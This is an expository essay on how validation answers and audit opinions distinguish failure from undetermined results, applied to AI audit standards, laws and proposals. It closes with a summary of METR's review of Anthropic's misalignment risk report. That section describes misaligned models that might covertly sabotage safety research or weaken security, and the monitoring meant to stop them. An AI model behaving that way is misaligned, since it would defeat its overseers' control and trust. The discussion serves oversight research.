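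GSA went ahead with its Central Certificate Validator. SecureIDNews' *GSA rolling out PKI validation service* (2009) announced a demonstration to agencies and suppliers on 21 July 2009. By then the plans extended beyond laboratories to systems that control doors and logins. Organisations could apply for access with GSA's *Central Certificate Validator Registration Form*, where they indicated whether they would connect card readers, host systems or both.

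*Central Certificate Validator SCVP Client Request and Server Response Profiles* (Giles and Ghadiali, 2011) specifies which of SCVP's many options the validator used. Giles and Ghadiali envisaged a free service open to any organisation and chose mostly the stricter settings. Each request covered one certificate and asked for the full check, including revocation. The client and server both signed their messages. The server sent no cached answers and identified each request by a hash.

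The profile was less suited to convincing outsiders. A client could ask for the policy's full parameters and the certificate chain, but the profile did not support revocation data as evidence. The server would not return a full copy of the request, and the request had no field for a past time.

Giles and Ghadiali also omit code 7, "not valid now", from their list of certificate statuses, though they keep all the check values for missing revocation data. This may be an oversight, since they write that all responses conform to RFC 5055. If the validator did not use code 7, it presumably reported an outage as "not valid". A door controller that ignored the check values would then have treated a good card like a revoked one.

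The January 2011 version of the profile also required clients to fill requestorText, the field Polk had proposed, with details of where the request came from. For a request from a door, these included the agency code, the street address and the building's security level. The server copied the text into its response, so a saved response would show which building the request came from.

In 2008 GSA told suppliers that it could not list SCVP products as a separate category. It later reversed this position, and SecureIDNews' *Ascertia ADSS SCVP server receives FIPS 201 certification* (2012) reports GSA's approval of Ascertia's server. In October 2016 GSA removed two older kinds of validation product from its approved list and named the SCVP category as their replacement. GSA's web page *Federal Information Processing Standard 201 (FIPS 201) Evaluation Program*, last reviewed in June 2018, mentions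 that new tests for SCVP servers were being developed.

Less than a year later, on 30 April 2019, GSA removed SCVP clients from its approved list because they were "not widely used in U.S. federal agencies", according to a notice in its *FIPS 201 Evaluation Program Announcements* (2022). In the same notice, GSA removed servers for OCSP, the simpler protocol for checking the status of individual certificates, because those products were mature and applications used them thousands of times a day. GSA ended its SCVP server tests on the same date and archived the test software in July 2021, according to the project page for its *ficam-scvp-testing*.

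Because SCVP has seen low use, there is little experience of how well a saved response holds up when somebody disputes it, which is the use most relevant to audits. The case for borrowing SCVP's fields therefore rests mainly on their logic. Low use does not show that the fields were badly designed. The suppliers complained in 2008 that no rule obliged anyone to buy the products, and GSA's notice covers only federal agencies.

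SCVP still appears in product documentation and proposals. HID Global's *SCVP Validation*, the documentation for a commercial validation product, presents it as a complement to OCSP. *CyberCUBE*, a slide presentation on the European Space Agency's event site, proposes using it in space systems to simplify the software on equipment with little computing power.

Civil aviation has a similar problem, because aircraft have limited bandwidth to the ground. *Use Case Validation Request TLS Extension* (Kopman, 2022) describes how SCVP could help when an aircraft sets up a secure connection. A server on the ground would send the SCVP request and pass the outcome to the aircraft. Supporters requested an IETF session on the necessary extension, but the request, *SCVP Validation Request TLS Extension* (Moskowitz, 2022), is marked "declined". Kopman's draft expired in November 2022.

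## Audit opinions on company accounts

Banks and investors rely on auditors' reports on company accounts every day, whereas few outsiders have had to rely on a saved SCVP response. Like a validation server, the auditor gives a signed answer to a defined question, which is whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under a particular set of accounting rules. Although much of the answer depends on judgement, the profession has strict rules for separating "the accounts are wrong" from "we could not tell".

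The international rules are in ISA 705, which national regulators reissue. South Africa's regulator, IRBA, issued it as *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. The US counterpart is *AS 3105*, from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. A new Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), applies to accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2026 and keeps the same choice of opinions.

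### Four opinions and two questions

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no significant error gives an unmodified opinion, which American auditors call "unqualified". It means that the accounts are fair in all material respects. The other three opinions are:

- A qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are fair except for a stated matter.
- An adverse opinion, which means that the accounts as a whole are not fair.
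- A disclaimer of opinion, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion.

The auditor chooses among these three by asking whether the accounts contain an error or evidence is missing, and then how serious the effect is or could be.

An error is material if it is serious enough to matter to a reasonable person who relies on the accounts. Under AS 3105, the auditor considers the error's size in dollars along with other factors, such as how important the affected item is to that particular business.

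A material error is also pervasive if it affects the accounts as a whole. Under ISA 705, this happens when its effects spread beyond particular items, when they are confined to a few items that make up a substantial part of the accounts, or when they concern a disclosure without which readers cannot understand the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
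| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair either "except for the effects" of a known error or "except for the possible effects" of something the auditor could not check. A newspaper that reports only that a company received a qualified opinion loses this distinction, just as a mail program does if it reads only SCVP's replyStatus.

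### A known overstatement

Suppose a furniture company reports total assets of $100 million and a profit before tax of $10 million. Its assets include unsold furniture recorded at its cost of $20 million, but the company can now sell that furniture for only $18 million. Accounting rules require the lower figure, so the company has overstated both its inventory and its profit by $2 million.

If the company corrects the accounts, the auditor can give an unmodified opinion. If it refuses, the auditor has to judge how the error affects the accounts. The true profit before tax is $8 million, a fifth less than reported, which is clearly material. The rest of the accounts are sound, so the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion. The report would describe the error and give the corrected amounts. At a tax rate of 25%, for example, profit after tax would fall from $7.5 million to $6 million.

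If the furniture were worth only $8 million, the reported profit of $10 million would really be a loss of $2 million. The auditor could well call that misstatement pervasive and give an adverse opinion.

To give an adverse opinion, an auditor needs evidence that the accounts are wrong, but doesn't always need to know by how much. In one of ISA 705's sample reports, a company has left a newly acquired subsidiary out of its group accounts. Nobody has worked out the effect, but the auditor knows that many items would change and gives an adverse opinion.

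### Inventory the auditor may not inspect

Now suppose the auditor has found no error, but the managers won't let anyone from the audit firm watch the inventory count at a warehouse that should hold $3 million of furniture. ISA 705 sets out what the auditor does next:

1. Ask the managers to lift the restriction.
2. If they refuse, tell the company's board and look for other evidence, perhaps delivery and sales records.
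3. If the other evidence is good enough, carry on as normal. A blocked procedure does not count as a limit on the audit if the auditor can establish the same facts another way.
4. If it is not good enough, judge how much difference an undetected error could make.

If the warehouse were empty, the profit of $10 million would fall to $7 million. That difference is material but probably not pervasive, so the auditor would give a qualified opinion. If the managers blocked the count of all $20 million of inventory, the company might have lost $10 million. The auditor must then withdraw from the audit if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

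The PCAOB is stricter than ISA 705 about restrictions imposed by the client. If they significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. An American auditor might therefore disclaim an opinion where an auditor under ISA 705 would give a qualified one.

Withheld evidence also differs from evidence that does not exist yet. If a customer is suing the furniture company, nobody can know the outcome before the court decides. Under AS 3105, the auditor can still give an unqualified opinion if the evidence available now supports the way the managers have reported the lawsuit. A qualified opinion or a disclaimer is appropriate if relevant evidence exists, or once existed, but the auditor couldn't get it.

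ISA 705 also requires auditors to disclaim an opinion in the rare case where they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot judge their combined effect. RFC 3379's "unknown" status would suit such a case.

### What goes with a disclaimer

The PCAOB requires an auditor who disclaims an opinion to give "all of the substantive reasons" for doing so, whereas an SCVP server may list only some of its reasons for rejecting a certificate. The auditor also may not use a disclaimer to avoid reporting a known error, so if some evidence is missing and other evidence shows that the accounts are wrong, the report must disclose both problems.

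Under both standards, after disclaiming an opinion or giving an adverse one on the accounts as a whole, the auditor can't add in the same report that, for example, the cash balance is correct under the same accounting rules. The PCAOB also tells an auditor who disclaims not to list the procedures the audit team carried out, because readers might take the list as reassurance.

This rule suits accounts, which readers use as a whole, but it would suit an AI audit poorly if the audit covers several separate risks. A hospital buying an AI system would want to know that the auditor completed the privacy tests, even if the auditor could not complete the tests of whether the system helps with cyberattacks. The auditor could give a separate verdict on each risk.

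### Naming the accounting rules

An audit opinion always refers to a set of accounting rules, called the financial reporting framework. A sample opinion in ISA 705 ends with the words "in accordance with International Financial Reporting Standards". The framework has the same role as a validation policy, because the same accounts can pass under one framework and fail under another. ISA 705 allows an auditor to give an unmodified opinion and an adverse opinion on the same accounts in a single report, provided each refers to a different framework.

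The auditor also names the auditing standards in the report, which govern how the auditor works. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor can give an unqualified opinion only if the audit followed the PCAOB's standards and the accounts conform to the framework.

Naming an accounting framework doesn't identify every method a company used, because a framework can allow more than one. In an example from AS 3105, a company switches from assuming that it sells its newest inventory first to assuming that it sells its oldest first. American rules permit both methods, but the auditor qualifies the opinion because the company has not justified the change. The sample reports also name the framework without an edition or a hash, so a reader has to work out from the date of the accounts which version of the rules applied.

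### Suitable criteria

Accountants also examine things other than past accounts, such as a company's internal controls. The international standard for this work, IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000), is closer to what an AI auditor does. Before accepting a job, the practitioner must determine whether the criteria are suitable, which means that they have five characteristics:

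- Relevance: they produce information that helps readers make decisions.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they produce unbiased information.
- Understandability: readers can understand the result.

The claim "The model is acceptably safe" would fail on reliability, since two competent auditors could easily disagree about what "acceptably" means. "The company ran every test in its safety policy before release" is much easier to check. But it may be incomplete if the policy ignores an important risk, and may not be neutral if the company wrote the policy to suit itself.

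Reliability is a looser requirement for audit opinions than for certificate validation, where Cooper requires different programs to derive the same result. ICAEW, an accountancy institute, expects only "reasonably consistent" evaluations, and only from practitioners with similar qualifications.

The intended readers must also have access to the criteria, either publicly or in the report itself. An auditor can use criteria written for one particular job, but not if the result would mislead readers. If the criteria serve a special purpose, the report must warn that the result may not suit other purposes.

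According to Brundage and colleagues, no set of audit criteria for frontier AI is universally accepted or detailed enough. Under ISAE 3000, if suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the practitioner can still examine that aspect, but may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. An AI auditor who followed this rule today could report on many narrow questions but would struggle to report on a company's safety as a whole.

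### What a person's signature adds

Unlike a server's signature, which identifies only the holder of a key, an auditor's signature shows who takes responsibility for a judgement. ISAE 3000 makes one person, the engagement partner, responsible for the overall quality of the work and requires that person to know the subject well enough to accept responsibility for the conclusion. If the report mentions an outside expert, its wording must not imply that the expert's involvement reduces this responsibility. RFC 3379, by contrast, lets a server pass its work to other servers without telling the client.

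If an audit is careless, a regulator can discipline the partner who signed it, and investors who lose money may be able to sue the firm. These consequences come from the law and the profession's rules rather than from the signature. In Britain, signing does not add to the partner's civil liability.

Countries also differ on whose name appears on the audit opinion. In the United States, the partner signs only the firm's name, as Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *What's in a Name*. Since 2017 the firm has had to name the partner on a separate form. The PCAOB had considered requiring personal signatures, but accounting firms objected that partners would face more lawsuits and audits would cost more.

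Studies of whether identifying the partner improves audits have had mixed results. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* summarises a 2013 study by Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, who found improvements after Britain required partners to sign. Companies reported fewer unusual accounting adjustments of the kind that can make profits look better, and auditors gave qualified opinions more often. Audit fees also rose.

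Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, studied a similar rule in the Netherlands and found no substantial change in audit quality. Their statistical checks suggest they would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

In the United States, Cunningham and colleagues compared companies before and after the 2017 rule. Several measures of audit quality improved, but they improved about as much in the comparison groups, such as companies that already named their partners. The rule had no statistically significant effect on eight of nine measures. This is weaker evidence about signatures, because the rule only required partners to be named on a form. A more recent article, *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (2023), still describes the overall evidence as mixed.

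Brundage and colleagues cite the British study to support having lead AI auditors sign their findings. They also point out that a signature could discourage a lead auditor from acting as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. That seems a better argument than the hope of higher audit quality, given the Dutch and American results. Readers can't tell from a name at the bottom of a report whether someone later changed the text, so an AI auditor would need a digital signature as well.

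### When a company refuses access

Brundage and colleagues propose that if an AI company refuses "without adequate justification" to give its auditor access to evidence, such as the results of an internal safety test, the auditor should "make adverse inferences". This usually means treating the refusal as a sign that the withheld evidence is bad. They say this is consistent with established practice, citing ISA 705 and AS 3105, and they want a fair process for settling disputes.

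The two standards don't support an adverse inference in that sense. Under ISA 705, when managers block the auditor and the auditor can't get enough evidence another way, the auditor qualifies the opinion, disclaims an opinion or withdraws. The standard allows an adverse opinion only when the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are wrong. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor also usually disclaims an opinion when the client seriously restricts the audit.

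The nearest thing to an adverse inference is a remark in ISA 705 that restrictions imposed by managers may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. An auditor who becomes suspicious may investigate further or reconsider whether to keep the client, but suspicion alone does not justify a finding of error.

The citation is fair if "adverse inference" means only that a company that refuses should not get a clean opinion, but then the reason for the refusal matters less than the proposal implies. An AI company may have a good reason to withhold something, such as a privacy law or the risk of a leak, but its auditor still lacks the evidence. Under ISA 705, the auditor chooses between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer whether the government has seized the company's records or its managers have blocked an inspection.

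Brundage and colleagues have a real problem to solve, because a company with bad results will prefer to hide them if "could not tell" does it less harm than "failed". A company that must publish audited accounts has strong reasons to avoid a disclaimer, but a disclaimer may do AI companies little harm because AI audits are mostly voluntary.

An auditor's withdrawal would do even less harm to a company that restricts access if nobody announced it. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner should normally turn down a job if the client's restrictions would lead to a disclaimer. An AI auditor who did the same would avoid giving a weak report false credibility, but the public might never learn that the company had refused access. A published disclaimer that describes the refusal would usually be more useful. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state what the auditor left out and whether denial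 of access was the reason.

An insurer or customer who reads such a disclaimer can assume the worst and refuse to do business with the company, even if the auditor has not declared the system unsafe.

Access could also be one of the audit criteria. If the criteria required the company to show its auditor all internal safety tests, the auditor would witness any refusal. The auditor could then truthfully report both that the company had failed the access requirement and that the system's safety was undetermined.

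## What standards and laws ask an AI audit report to say

As of late 2026, AI auditors have no equivalent of ISA 705. There are several proposals and voluntary standards, and one American state has passed a law making audits compulsory from 2028. These texts overlap but differ on points that matter to someone who sees only an audit's result.

The fullest proposal is still the one by Brundage and colleagues. Testing organisations have also written a standard for themselves, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum network. Transluce's invitation to the network's public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, AVERI, RAND and SecureBio. Two of the speakers also co-wrote the Brundage paper, so the two texts are not independent. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard.

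*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on tests that software grades. The network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States and Britain.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent proposal. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be licensed bodies that check AI systems against set requirements.

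### The parts of a report

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to contain:

- **Scope:** the risks the auditor examined, anything the auditor left out, and why.
- **Assurance level:** how much confidence the conclusions deserve.
- **Conclusions:** the auditor's overall view, with any reservations.
- **Reasoning:** how the auditor reached each conclusion.
- **Recommendations:** how the company could fix any problems.
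- **Documentation:** the detailed analysis, as far as confidentiality allows.

The reasoning should be detailed enough that a second auditor with the unredacted report and the same access could repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion, except where those steps rely on techniques that only the first auditor has.

In one sample conclusion, the auditor agrees with the company that its models currently pose a low risk. Under ISAE 3000, "low" has the same weakness as "acceptably safe", so the report would have to define it.

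### Four levels of assurance

Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor mostly uses the model through its API, the interface customers' programs use. "Gray-box" access reveals part of a system's inner workings, and "white-box" access reveals all of them.

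| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, and some internal information | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, safety documents, staff interviews | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
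| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | No one has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

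The costs are rough estimates. Only AAL-1 was in use when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An AAL-1 auditor can catch a model that writes working attack code under standard tests, but will miss an ability that takes skilled prompting to bring out. An AAL-2 auditor can also discover that a company published only its most flattering test results. Neither is likely to uncover determined fraud. AAL-4 is meant to withstand such fraud, and the paper suggests using it, for example, to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

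The level measures the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, and an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises "audited at AAL-3" therefore hasn't told its customers what the auditor concluded, although many of them would mistake the number for a grade.

A single numbered level also combines duration, access and trust, which don't always rise together. For example, an auditor with white-box access for only three weeks doesn't clearly fit any level. SCVP handles a similar problem more simply by letting the client request named checks and returning a result for each. An AI audit report could likewise list the auditor's access and methods beside the level.

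### Which system the conclusion covers

A validation server has to identify the certificate it checked. Kalkar and colleagues want an IVO to identify the system it audited, but in much more detail. The record would name the system's version, components and permitted uses, the other software it connects to, and the people it affects. The audit's conclusion would apply only within those limits. If a company uses one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, an audit of the screening would not cover the emails.

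The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record the model version, the settings and the provider that ran the model. The provider matters because two companies can offer the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. SecureBio discloses which configurations it tested and how long it had access. It often tests a model before release, so it asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get.

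The network also wants evaluators to record a "commit hash" of their test code, which is a fingerprint of one saved version. Someone who later received the code could use the hash to confirm that it was the version the evaluator used. The model is identified only by the name and version number that its developer gave it, so the evaluator can identify the test code more reliably than the model.

### Live certification

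Even a correct identification goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", in which a conclusion remains valid only while its stated conditions hold.

Suppose an auditor certifies version 4.1 of a model in March, with a particular safety filter switched on and access only through the developer's own service. The certificate would state those three conditions and define what counts as a material change. If the developer removed the filter in June, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed the change. A simpler alternative is to give the certificate an expiry date.

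An audit would need to check different things at different intervals. An auditor might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review each major release or serious incident as it happens. Software would have to monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously.

Certificates for websites and email work in much the same way, with an expiry date and a means of revocation. But revocation works only if relying parties can look up the current status. A hospital that downloaded the March report won't learn about the June downgrade from its own copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could run a public tracker of each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Without such a tracker, updates to a live certification would reach only the people whom the company or the auditor told.

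The scheme also depends on someone noticing the change. The company is supposed to warn the auditor in advance, much as Ben has to report that his key was stolen, and automated monitoring would catch some of the changes it doesn't report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold for which changes are material, so one auditor might reopen a certificate after a small update that another would ignore.

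### The criteria behind the conclusion

The AI texts are weaker than RFC 3379 on naming the rules applied. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply predefined criteria and record them in the working documentation. But the report has no separate heading for the criteria, and the public summary need contain only the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. An insurer could therefore read that a company "passed" without learning which rules it passed, like the accountant who receives Maria's forwarded answer with no policy in it. Adding a line to the summary that names the criteria would fix this.

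Kalkar and colleagues would have the IVO write a plan before testing that states the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The IVO would have to document and justify any later change to the plan, and the final report would separate planned tests from those added during testing. This makes it harder to run many tests and report only the ones that support a preferred answer.

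The International Network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring and document how they score it, but its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results. An evaluator could follow all of it and report that a model scored 62% on a hacking test, with a margin of error, without saying whether that score is dangerous. The guidance also excludes tests of safeguards, AI agents and how a model tends to behave. It is a good guide to recording tests, but an auditor would need other rules to reach a verdict from those records.

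### Limits on access and missing evidence

Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to report a denial of access. If SecureBio's access was insufficient, it says so in its public report and also explains the likely effect on its judgement of the risk.

Only Kalkar and colleagues provide for a separate undetermined result. They want reports to distinguish what passed, what failed and what the auditor could not assess because information was missing. They would accept "a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence" as a valid outcome. They aim to stop companies from gaming an audit by withholding information.

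The IVO would record each request for information with its reasons and timing, and the company could object and offer an alternative. If they could not agree, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. A reader could then tell whether the auditor was refused evidence or never asked for it.

Sometimes the audited organisation doesn't have the evidence either. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside software company, FAST Enterprises, for data about the agency's own algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply it completely and on time. A bank or hospital that uses another company's AI model would be in a similar position, so Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share information with auditors of deployed systems.

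Without a separate status for undetermined results, an undetermined result can read as a favourable one. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That could mean that strong tests gave a clear negative result, or that the tests were too weak to reveal anything. The assurance level gives the reader some indication of which is true, but it describes the whole audit rather than this one question.

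### Who can edit the report or hold it back

Most proposals accept that the public will see less than the company does. Under the Brundage proposal, the company's board and relevant executives receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases. Other employees and government bodies may get a lightly redacted version. The company can publish a summary, and the auditor attaches a statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator or a standards body settles disputes over redactions.

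Kalkar and colleagues propose a different division of access, in which the company and the body that licenses IVOs would see everything. When an audit covers both a developer and a business that uses its model, each would see the findings about its own system but not the other's secrets. The company could dispute a finding before a panel of other IVOs, and unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record. Every evaluation would also produce a public statement of the overall result, its limits and exactly what the IVO examined.

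SecureBio writes its own public reports. Developers see them before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

SecureBio lists publishing an independent report among its additional practices beyond AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues summarise AEF-1 as covering the evaluator's identity, scope, limits on access and any constraints on publication. This suggests that the standard allows contracts to restrict publication, as long as the evaluator discloses the restriction.

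Such contracts are still an issue. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen.

### The Illinois audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes some of these ideas legal requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. The act applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year.

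The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements;
- any material deviations, with explanations and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the people involved in the audit and any conflicts of interest;
- the methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor.

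The auditor therefore judges whether the company complied, and a favourable answer doesn't mean that its models are safe. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the act lets the developer choose those thresholds. A company that faithfully follows a lax framework could get a good report. The report also need not list the model versions the auditor examined.

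The act also doesn't mention an undetermined result. It requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, and the standards for financial audits let auditors disclaim an opinion. An AI auditor might borrow that practice, but the act doesn't settle whether a disclaimer would satisfy the yearly requirement.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. Even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an investigator might obtain it later.

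The act does not require the auditor to confirm that the summary is fair, a step Brundage and colleagues propose. It does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. This gives some protection against a distorted summary, but the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The table compares the texts on five points. The AEF-1 row describes the standard as SecureBio applies it.

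| Text | Identity of the system | Criteria | Limits on access | Control over publication | Undetermined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Stated in live certificates | Recorded, but not required in the public summary | Stated, with reasons | Company may publish a summary that the auditor confirms as fair | No separate status |
| AEF-1 (SecureBio) | Tested configurations disclosed | Tests and settings disclosed | Stated, with likely effect | Evaluator redacts; developer can't hide bad results | No separate status |
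| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Version, provider and settings | Scoring method, but no interpretation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Version, components and uses | Fixed in a plan before testing | Stated | Company may respond but not suppress material findings | "Insufficient evidence" |
| Illinois General Assembly | Not required | The act itself | Only the nature of the information reviewed | Developer redacts and must publish | Not mentioned |

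### Other laws on outside assessors

California requires much less. Under SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that summarises, among other things, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". That wording does not require the developer to name the evaluators, and a developer could apparently comply by stating that none were involved. Illinois uses the same phrase for its release reports.

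New York's RAISE Act is a similar law on frontier AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two more bills, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for IVOs that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Companies do not have to use an IVO. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. The version CalMatters summarised before the signing would then prohibit unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits the bill covers. Both bills mainly concern who may audit.

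Connecticut has a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues note that a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A judge might then have to decide whether an audit of one version is relevant to the version that caused the harm. The report will settle that only if it identifies the audited system precisely.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for outside evaluations and sets standards for model tests. According to the International Network, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the result should not come from a flaw in the test, it should hold outside the test, and others should be able to reproduce it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the transparency chapter requires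 signatories to keep a model's documentation current and preserve it for ten years after release. That documentation could help a reader identify the model an old report was about.

The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Draft rules would let it demand a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access the company gives its own staff. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this as a step towards rigorous evaluation. These rules concern what a regulator can see, so a hospital or insurer would benefit only if the Commission published its findings.

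The federal audit measures that Kalkar and colleagues list as of October 2026 are all proposals. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, licensed IVOs would assess the largest developers every six months. A discussion draft from June would also require audits twice a year, but would override some state laws on AI. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead of the state's own only if the federal law requires audits that are at least roughly as strict. NIST (2026) has opened a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

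### For and against a standard report

A standard report would let a buyer compare two companies. Brundage and colleagues argue that replacing today's individually negotiated contracts with standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. If every report had to disclose the same limits on access, a company would gain less by choosing an auditor who asked for little access. A standard form cannot, however, prevent a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

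The main objection is that standards turn into box-ticking. Once a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure and neglect its purpose (Goodhart's law). A company that has to show "three weeks of outside testing" will arrange three weeks, even if the testers need ten. AI also changes within months, while standards take years to revise. The people who drafted the EU code's safety chapter saw this problem and, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, asked the Commission to announce, when it published the code, a way of updating the chapter.

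Brundage and colleagues propose fixing an audit's general goals but leaving its methods flexible. The UK AI Security Institute reports that government participants at the International Network's meeting in San Diego did not agree on how flexible templates should be.

Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that the first standards will suit the wrong readers. They think the new laws and bills are built around frontier companies and treat safety mainly as a question of catastrophic risk. A hospital might care more about whether a system works reliably with its own patients and staff, and a template designed around bioweapons would have no place to report that.

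Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score will then mean little. In biology, the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute describes the Canadian AI Safety Institute's approach as "selective disclosure", in which the evaluator explains the purpose and method but withholds sensitive data. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute also recommends explaining the context of use, such as whether a test represents a typical user or a malicious one.

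SecureBio reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't work out which tasks a model failed. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares the model's results on those with its results on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen may have learned the answers.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit the documentation, but it hardly applies to the rest of the report. An evaluator can state the model version, the criteria, the limits on access and the status of each question without revealing any test items.

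## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR staff members, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A validation server has no status that expresses both judgments.

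### The claim under review

Anthropic published the report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary written the next day.

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. Anthropic uses its models inside the company, so a misaligned one might, for example, sabotage safety research or weaken the company's security. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from such behaviour as "low". It had rated the risk "very low" in February, and it thought the evidence in August could still plausibly support that rating.

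The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Ability (claim 1):** the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.
- **Alignment (claims 2 to 4):** the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm. A severe hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and the expected harm from faults that appear only in some situations is low.
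- **Safeguards (claims 5 and 6):** monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. For a hidden fault that affects everything, Anthropic says only "somewhat likely".
- **Everything else (claims 7 and 8):** Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, and the risk that someone deliberately builds in a fault is low.

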